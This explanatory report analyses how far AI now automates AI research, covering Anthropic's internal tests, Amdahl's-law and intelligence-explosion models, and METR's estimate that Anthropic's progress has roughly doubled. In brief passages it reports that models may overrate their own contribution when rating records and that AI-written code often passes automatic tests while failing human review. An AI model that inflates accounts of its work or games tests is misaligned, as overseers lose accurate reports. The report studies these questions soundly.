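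A second Anthropic test measures judgement more directly. The company took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

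Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. The company also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Comparing the overall judgement of models and researchers would require knowing how often researchers make each kind of move. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful because both figures come from the same moments, but the difference is only about 17 moments.

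A stricter test would give agents research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on, so the models could not have learned the answers from the papers. The agents would have to do the engineering and write a paper, which the original researchers would judge.

A test based on writing papers would require models to convince experts that a finding matters. Anthropic's study did not require this, because its agents had a numerical score that showed whether they were succeeding. Models may be much better at improving a known measure than at deciding what is worth measuring, and a study in which people supply the measure cannot show whether this is so.

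However, testing agents on a couple of questions would not be enough. Agents that could write an acceptable paper on 70% of such questions would still fail on two out of two 9% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures would rule out only success rates above about 78%. Two failures also would not distinguish well between success rates of 10% and 30%, because they would occur 81% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. Even a 10% success rate could be valuable to a company that can run hundreds of projects and has people to pick out the good ones.

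The test would also need a human baseline, because the original researchers might be demanding judges and many human papers are rejected too. A fair test would give some human researchers the same questions and amount of time, and have the judges assess the papers without knowing who wrote them. Anthropic's study covered only one research problem, so it is weak evidence for any claim about research taste in general.

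### Ratings of the whole process

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to cover the company's research as a whole. It rates different research tasks by how much of the work AI does. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

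Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no measured area had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution without human help.

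AL4 is close to what this report calls substantial automation. By Anthropic's own figures, about a quarter of its research had reached that level by August, and most of the rest still needed close human direction. The increase over six months is very large, even if the exact percentages are doubtful.

There are good reasons to doubt these ratings. Anthropic had its own models make them from Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overrate its own contribution, or miss an unrecorded conversation in which a researcher decided what the project should be. Written records probably capture the lower levels of research work better than the higher ones.

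The percentage also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks. If it counts a hundred small repairs and one decision about next year's research as 101 tasks, AI could lead 99% of them while people still handle the most important one. Epoch AI has proposed a shared list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. This would make companies' figures easier to compare and show in more detail where AI helps. Epoch AI acknowledges that a list alone would not be enough to monitor or forecast automation.

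Surveying staff is another option, but the answers depend heavily on the questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR recommended that the company reframe its surveys on model use, ask more people and offer finer response options.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an outside organization, found that people still controlled the research at Anthropic in October 2026 and used AI mostly as an assistant. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

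In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities. A large amount of agent work per researcher would not show that the agents can work alone, because people may have to correct much of it.

### The forecast for 2032

The evidence on automation is strong for engineering and for experiments with a clear goal. Evidence on generating ideas is mixed and comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. There is almost no evidence on strategy and leadership, apart from company statements that people still set the direction.

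The Institute for Progress cites a METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Like any forecast of this kind, it needs an assumption about how fast capabilities will grow and another about how much research each level of capability can automate. Years of data can inform the first assumption, but the second is much harder to check because it requires estimating how capable a system must be to do work that no AI system has yet done well.

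In the earlier calculation, models reach three-month tasks between the end of 2027 and early 2029. A date of 2032 leaves at least three more years for reliability and performance on messier work to catch up. That seems reasonable if research taste improves along with coding, perhaps with a short lag. But if taste depends on something that present training methods don't supply, extending the coding trend will give the wrong date, however carefully METR has measured it. The small improvement on Anthropic's next-step test is weak evidence that taste is improving along with coding.

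A figure of 99% also falls short of full automation. Suppose a company's research consists of 1,000 tasks a week, and five of them are decisions about which questions to pursue. If AI did the other 995, or 99.5%, the forecast would have come true for that company even though people still made all five decisions. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have given estimates of full automation by 2028, an earlier date and a more demanding standard than the forecast's. They know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but their companies have a commercial interest in the prediction, and the published evidence on whether AI can choose research questions is too limited to support it.

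## Why the degree of automation matters so much

A company that has automated all of its AI research could make progress far faster than one that has automated 99% of it, even though the two may look almost equally far along. This is because work that still depends on people limits how much a company gains from doing everything else faster.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI takes over work that took 80 of those days and does it ten times faster, in 8 days. The remaining work still takes 20 days, so the whole project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5x.

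More generally, let f be the share of the original time that AI takes over, and s the number of times faster that AI does this share. If the original project took 1 unit of time, the new one takes (1 − f) for the human part and f/s for the AI part. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, and use it to calculate how much faster a whole system becomes when only some of its parts speed up.

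| Share of work automated (f) | AI 10x faster | AI 100x faster | AI instant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |
| 100% | 10x | 100x | no limit |

Automating half the work can at most double the speed of research. Going from 98% to 99% also doubles the maximum speed-up, from 50x to 100x, because it halves the work left for people. The extra percentage point matters this much only if AI does its share extremely fast. At ten times human speed, it raises the speed-up only from 8.5x to 9.2x.

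Because f is a share of time, published figures on automation don't measure it directly. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. If coding used to take 40% of the research staff's time (a figure chosen for illustration), AI has taken over about 32% of the work, and at ten times human speed this makes research about 1.4 times faster. A forecast that AI will do 99% of research tasks doesn't give f either. If the last 1% of tasks used to take 10% of the time, the maximum speed-up is 10x, not 100x.

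Checking also counts as human work. Suppose AI does 99 days of a 100-day project instantly, and people need one day to do the rest and five days to check the results. The project then takes six days, which is about 17 times faster. Without the checks, it would be 100 times faster. The closer a company gets to full automation, the more speed it gives up by keeping people involved, and competition makes that loss harder to accept.

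The law may be too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the human part of the work as fixed. When there is a clear score to aim at, a company with enough chips might make up for missing judgement by running many mediocre experiments.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Amdahl's law on its own describes a one-off gain. In an intelligence explosion, the gains would have to keep building on each other.

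Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this loop in a March 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They argued that full automation could plausibly set off a "software intelligence explosion", driven by better software without extra chips. Their argument depends on software efficiency, which is how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. In the simplest version of the argument, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But new discoveries tend to get harder to find.

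The balance between these two effects depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r is 1 if doubling that effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company and takes six months to double the cumulative total. Efficiency has then risen by a factor of 2^r, so the AI workforce gets 2^r times as much done each month. But the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, because the total is now twice as large. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

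time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2 / 2^r

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, the workforce becomes 2.3 times as fast, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, the workforce becomes only 1.6 times as fast, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long.

| Doubling of research effort | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
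|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 6.0 months | 7.4 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 6.0 months | 13.8 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 6.0 months | 39.0 months |
| All ten | 35 months | 60 months | 182 months |
| Total gain in software efficiency | 4,096x | 1,024x | 128x |

At an r of 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would fit into less than four years. No real process can do this, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of what chips can do, though an explosion could be very large before it stops. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore includes the distance to those limits in its model. At an r of 0.7, progress never quite stops, but ten doublings take about 15 years. The second doubling differs by only about two months between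 the two cases, so it would be hard to tell them apart early on.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, uses an even simpler model, in which AI's research capability C improves at a rate proportional to its current level:

dC/dt = kC

This produces exponential growth with a constant doubling time, as in the middle column of the table. Lermen says that even conservative assumptions lead to exponential growth, but he acknowledges that the model leaves out diminishing returns, slow experiments, and shortages of data and hardware. With an r below 1, growth would be slower than exponential. Steady exponential growth would also be an acceleration only if it were faster than the present trend. Lermen calculates that effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency) already doubles about every 3.7 months, because compute doubles every 7 months and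 software efficiency every 8.

Partial automation weakens the loop even if r is high. At an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, so research has to get at least 78% faster each time or the acceleration fades. With full automation, it gets 100% faster. If people still do 20% of the work, Amdahl's law implies that going from 10 to 20 times human speed on the automated part makes research only 17% faster, far below the 78% needed. If people do just 1% of the work, the same step makes research 83% faster, which is enough. But the next step, from 20 to 40 times human speed, makes it only 71% faster, so the acceleration fades unless AI takes over the last 1% too.

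Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". They think spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

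### Estimates of r

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown exponentially for a long time, r is roughly the ratio of their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have about tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1, the value that separates acceleration from fading. Even a small error could therefore change the conclusion.

The errors may be large. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the annual gain in software efficiency that range from 1.5x for the initial training of small models to 10x for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1. Uncertainty about effort widens the range. If efficiency tripled while effort only doubled, r would be about 1.6.

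Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly. They usually infer it from the growth in capabilities that additional compute doesn't explain, so any compute they fail to count looks like better software. This problem has worsened because little is known about the compute behind models released since 2024. Ho and Whitfill conclude that empirical work on the software intelligence explosion has so far relied on flawed data and models. There are also fewer independent estimates than reports. Davidson and Houlden note that their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

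Dean Ball describes the intuitions on each side in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Sceptics point to diminishing returns. If ten times more compute raises a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, the next tenfold increase raises it only from 99% to 99.9%. Optimists reply that AI research has plenty of easy improvements left, and cite Dario Amodei's claim that individual companies make their software about four times more efficient each year. With effort tripling, that would mean r is about 1.3.

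The reliability example supports diminishing returns less than it seems to, because whether returns diminish depends partly on what people measure. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. The gain from 99% to 99.9% is small for a single step, but it makes the model far more useful for long research tasks.

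Sceptics can also point to older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1, because steady progress would require growing effort even at an r of 1.2. The question is whether better AI could supply that growth by itself.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

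So far, we have assumed that doubling the AI workforce doubles research. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so Davidson and Houlden treat cognitive labour and experimental compute as separate inputs. Companies rely heavily on experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experimental training runs, and the rest went into final ones.

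Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1% more expensive relative to researchers, the elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of researchers to chips. At zero, the company can't replace chips with researchers at all, just as a taxi firm can't make up for missing cars by hiring more drivers. At a high elasticity, extra thinking can replace many experiments.

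A standard formula for combining labour L and experimental compute E into research effort R is:

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Here a is the weight of labour. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × E^(1 − a). By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, so a third is a reasonable rough value for a. If AI then multiplies the research workforce by 100 while the number of chips stays the same, research gets 1.5 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5, 4.6 times faster at 1, and 16 times faster at 2. The speedup has no upper limit at an elasticity of 1 or above, but at 0.5 even an infinite workforce could not raise it above 1.5x.

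Even without a ceiling, an explosion is not guaranteed. At an elasticity of 1, doubling only the workforce makes research just 26% faster. For the loop to sustain itself with a fixed stock of chips, r would then have to be above 3, higher than any value worked out above.

There are good reasons to expect some substitution. Besides choosing better experiments, AI researchers could reduce the compute each one needs, as Mythos Preview did when it sped up a small training run 52x. If better software reduces the compute needed per experiment as quickly as it expands the AI workforce, the number of experiments can grow as fast as the workforce, and the loop keeps its full strength.

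The main counterargument is that experiments may have to grow along with the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency in the initial phase of training has improved by about 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. If much of this improvement appears only at large scale, researchers can't find it with small experiments. Large experiments may also stay expensive however good the software gets, because a company that can train today's best model with half the chips will probably use the other half to train a better one.

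Past data can't easily settle this, because staff and chips have grown together. Staff at the leading companies have grown by about 2x to 3x a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3x a year. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate their effects by studying changes in the relative price of labour and compute. The Cunningham paper, which they co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models require proportionally larger experiments.

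Even with enough chips, a thousand AI researchers working at the same time may achieve less than one researcher working a thousand times as long, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a 2026 Epoch AI report cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that such limits could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

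The supply of chips can grow too. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a further feedback loop, but expect it to be slower than the software loop. Shortages of power or capital could also constrain it. Progress would therefore continue under a compute bottleneck, but its pace could depend on how fast companies build data centres.

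### Four pictures of the future

Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold. Their report describes four such pictures, which differ in whether people remain necessary and whether research keeps producing gains.

In the *explosion*, AI takes over an ever larger share of the research. At first this makes research perhaps 20% more productive, but the gain later grows to 10x, 100x and 1,000x. By Amdahl's law, a gain of 1,000x leaves people with at most 0.1% of the original work. The explosion therefore depends on AI soon overcoming every human bottleneck. It also depends on each round of improvement being large enough to drive the next.

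The *fizzle* scenario is based on the same assumption about automation, but not the one about returns. AI takes over more of the research, but the discoveries are too small for the gains to compound, so capabilities level off.

In the *Amdahl's law* picture, AI never takes over certain tasks, such as thinking up whole new research programmes or running data centres. These tasks limit how fast research can go, so progress stays manageable and people remain closely involved. This assumes that people keep a fairly large share of the work, because if they kept only 1% and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go nearly 100 times faster.

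The *expanding pie* picture is that automation keeps creating new work for people. Once AI can build a thousand training environments, for example, somebody may have to work out which of them teach a model anything useful. That job hardly existed when people built a few by hand. AI could automate 99% of today's research tasks while researchers stay as busy as ever with new ones. Progress could still be very fast, because the new work might be more valuable than the old. This picture fails if AI learns to do new tasks as soon as they appear.

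AI research could also move from one picture to another. If the tasks left to humans in the Amdahl's law picture are merely difficult for AI, progress might stay manageable for years and then accelerate suddenly when AI learns to do them.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition has three parts:

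returns to research × growth in research effort as AI improves × growth in AI capability as software improves > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. From past models, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. With r at about 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point has to raise effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

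In February 2025, when Claude Code came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude's score has since risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives a measured figure of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 47%, less than half of what the condition requires.

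The true figure for those 16 points is probably lower still. The fourfold gain is the staff's estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The estimate covers how much faster people do their own work, but research also depends on chips. If the real gain was twofold, the figure drops to about 4% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Claude Opus 4.8.

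But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies would be unlikely to do this unless they found the models much more useful. The increase also suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. If software efficiency has not kept up, r is lower than the paper assumes.

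The threshold depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%. The measured 9% would then be enough for the loop to sustain itself. The paper's finding that the loop can't yet do so is reasonable as a central estimate, but it doesn't hold under the highest estimate the paper lists.

Two of the paper's authors are similarly cautious in a 2026 note for METR. They describe these calculations as "very loose" and a first draft, and call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster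 (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8%. Those forecasts came before most of the recent progress in automation.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. On the paper's central numbers, each software improvement eventually leads to another about 0.56 times as large. If extra staff and chips alone would raise software efficiency by 10%, the loop adds 5.6%, then about 3.1%, and so on, for a total gain of nearly 23%. Someone who doubts that an explosion is possible therefore has reason to expect some acceleration.

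Faster improvement in algorithms might also not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in skills where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. AI agents could then become very good at optimising the training of their successors while progress on messier work remained slow. The gains might later spread to other skills, for instance if the agents discovered a way for models to learn from far less data.

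## Whether AI has already sped up AI progress

When the Institute for Progress published its assessment in August 2026, the public had little evidence on whether partial automation was speeding up AI progress. The best evidence so far is from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. If METR is right, the second step of the argument is already under way at one company. But Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the public version, and the published evidence is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a threefold one.

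### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied records that AI companies normally keep secret. The records included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training, measures of how efficiently Anthropic's methods use compute and data, staff numbers, and internal surveys, according to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

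Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are a little less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

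Employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. AI was not yet making the most important contributions to the main stages of model training on its own, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Under Amdahl's law, the pace of progress could still double once AI does half the work almost instantly.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further gains over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or compute for experiments, and found no strong evidence of any. However, its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final answer. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which makes it one of the hardest for outsiders to assess.

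### Measuring acceleration from a change of slope

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers plot each model's score against its date, fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and compare the slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year after the change / points gained per year before it

METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9x for Anthropic since October 2025. At that rate, a hypothetical company whose models used to gain 10 points a year would now gain 19, making almost two years of past progress in one year. Each doubling of software efficiency adds a roughly constant number of points to this kind of index, so even a straight line represents fast improvement. A steeper line means that the doublings are happening sooner.

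The 1.9x estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, which is wide partly because few new models come out in a single year. The interval is also valid only if METR set up the comparison correctly. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. The choice of method therefore adds more doubt at the lower end than statistical noise does, and at 1.1x there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

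One such choice is the baseline. Suppose the best models in the industry improve by 15 points a year, and a company that starts 8 points behind catches up in one year. Its models gain 23 points, about 1.5 times the industry's rate, even though the industry's rate has not increased. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early rate of progress may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change since then.

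When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the drop. The first is that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, which would make 1.9x too high. The second is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse guide to real progress. The data do not clearly support one explanation over the other, so a cautious reader would give the 1.4x figure considerable weight.

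The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Because they are at the end of the trend line, they have a large effect on its slope. Mowshowitz notes that with the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress returned to its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models make that argument untenable. They at least make it much harder to defend, because a single jump should not be followed by several more models on the steeper line.

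Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer or another model can grade. METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. According to METR's *Notes* in March 2026, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Scores on such tests can therefore make a model look more useful than it is.

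If test scores always exaggerated a model's usefulness by the same proportion, both lines would be too steep, but the ratio of their slopes would stay the same. To create a false acceleration, the exaggeration would have to grow. That could happen if Anthropic had recently put more effort into training its models on tasks that are easy to grade, so that they improved faster on benchmarks than on messy work. METR lists the index's focus on easily graded tasks as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. METR also gives reasons for a possible underestimate, including signs that some growth rates have risen further and that the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

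### How much of it is due to AI

If a company's AI progress speeds up, AI is only one possible cause. The company might have bought more chips, hired more researchers, found better data or had an unusually good idea.

METR, which had the internal figures, is most confident in ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic has used more and more of it, and bigger training runs produce better models, but steady growth in compute would contribute to a steady rise in scores. It could explain a faster rise only if compute growth had itself sped up. METR's finding does not cover the chips researchers use for experiments, and having more of those can also speed up a company's progress.

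The effects of hiring and new ideas are harder to separate from the effect of AI. Staff numbers show whether the workforce grew faster than before, but ten new employees may matter less than one exceptional researcher. METR had some data attributing progress to particular members of staff, which could help. If people thought of a new training method and AI ran the experiments that made it work, there is no simple way to say what share of the discovery belongs to AI. It would be more useful to know how much later the company would have made the discovery without AI, but nobody can observe that.

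METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. These judgements are consistent if the other causes were mostly one-off gains, such as a new method that raised scores for a few months and then stopped adding to the rate of progress.

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's share. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats the calculation for METR's low and high figures, and for a case in which AI accounts for only half the acceleration.

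| Total acceleration | AI's own effect, if it caused 50% | AI's own effect, if it caused 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 1.50x | 2.14x |

The central estimate is a large effect, but an effect of 1.1x or 1.2x is well within METR's stated uncertainty. The calculation assumes that progress without AI would have continued at least at its old rate. If new discoveries are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, in which case AI contributed more than the table suggests.

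METR could not compare Anthropic with a similar company doing the same research without AI, so it attributed the speedup to AI by ruling out other explanations and drawing on employees' reports. This is reasonable evidence that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, but the 80% figure is much less well supported than the finding about training compute.

### The trend in public models

Data on released models also show an acceleration, but an earlier one. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found a clear speed-up in several, around the time in 2024 when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. It warned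 that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The 2024 acceleration came before AI agents did much of the work at AI companies, and its timing suggests that a new training method caused it. A steeper trend is therefore not necessarily evidence that automation is speeding up research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already falls in the faster of Epoch AI's two periods. This means METR found a second acceleration, at least for Anthropic.

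Public models do not yet clearly show that second acceleration. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, about the same as its earlier estimate. Benjamin Todd considered the question in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, soon after Mythos Preview appeared. Outside estimates put the model on the existing trend in Epoch AI's index. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

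METR's finding could still be correct, because Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, while METR had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's index also uses a different and probably larger set of benchmarks, some of them internal. But if the whole industry had doubled its pace a year ago, the public index should show some sign of it by now. Given the public data, a recent acceleration, or one concentrated at Anthropic, is more likely than a general doubling since October 2025.

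Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview (the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks) described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to Mowshowitz, and a later one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7x. He says METR reached 1.9x by adding recent internal models. The sequence is not a monthly record of how fast research was accelerating, because the rise from 1.7x to 1.9x partly reflects the extra data. The April statement also covered only the speed-up due to AI, while the slope of the index includes every cause.

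### What employees report and produce

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the index shows. In a March 2026 survey, 130 employees gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, The Decoder reports. In METR's later investigation, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

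The 12x figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. The people who respond may be the most enthusiastic users. If the figure is a mean, a few very large answers could also account for much of it. For example, if nine people report a threefold gain and one reports a 93-fold gain, the mean is 12. Outside the company, METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported a median change of 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. METR doubts that the gain was as large as they believed.

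Employees' output also provides some evidence. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this increase implies in a note for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). Kwa stresses that the conclusions are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree.

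His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If M is the increase in code and β the share of time that used to go into coding, the gain in a researcher's total output is:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The total gain is much smaller than eightfold because researchers also have to choose experiments, interpret results and talk to each other. Kwa found that the size of the gain barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for this other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time out of coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding extremely productive, which would also free many hours for other work. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their time coding, so a smaller hourly gain is enough to explain the extra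 code. The total gain stays between about 2.7x and 2.9x across a wide range of assumptions.

The larger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa gets a gain of 1.8x to 2.1x after making a rough correction for this and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5x seems reasonable, but it depends on guesses about the value of code, which Anthropic's own records could help to check.

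Research also needs compute, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes the company's research less than 2.5 times as fast. A simple way to adjust for this is to raise the productivity gain to a power that represents the importance of labour. Kwa cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55 for this power. The share of salaries in the cost of training models suggests one third. The table applies both values to the reported gains, holding compute fixed.

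| Source of the estimate | Gain in productivity | Research speed-up (power of 1/3) | Research speed-up (power of 0.55) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kwa's simplest model | 2.8x | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| Staff using Mythos Preview | 4x | 1.6x | 2.1x |
| Staff using Mythos 5 | 6x | 1.8x | 2.7x |
| Staff using the best internal model | 12x | 2.3x | 3.9x |

If labour has a weight of a third, even a true 12-fold gain would make research only 2.3 times as fast, so the 12x poll is closer to consistent with a doubling of progress than it first appears. But these reports can't confirm METR's estimate, because the same table shows they are compatible with a research speed-up of anywhere from 1.6x to almost 4x, before allowing for exaggeration by the staff.

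### The 2025 trial and why it is hard to repeat

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised controlled trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

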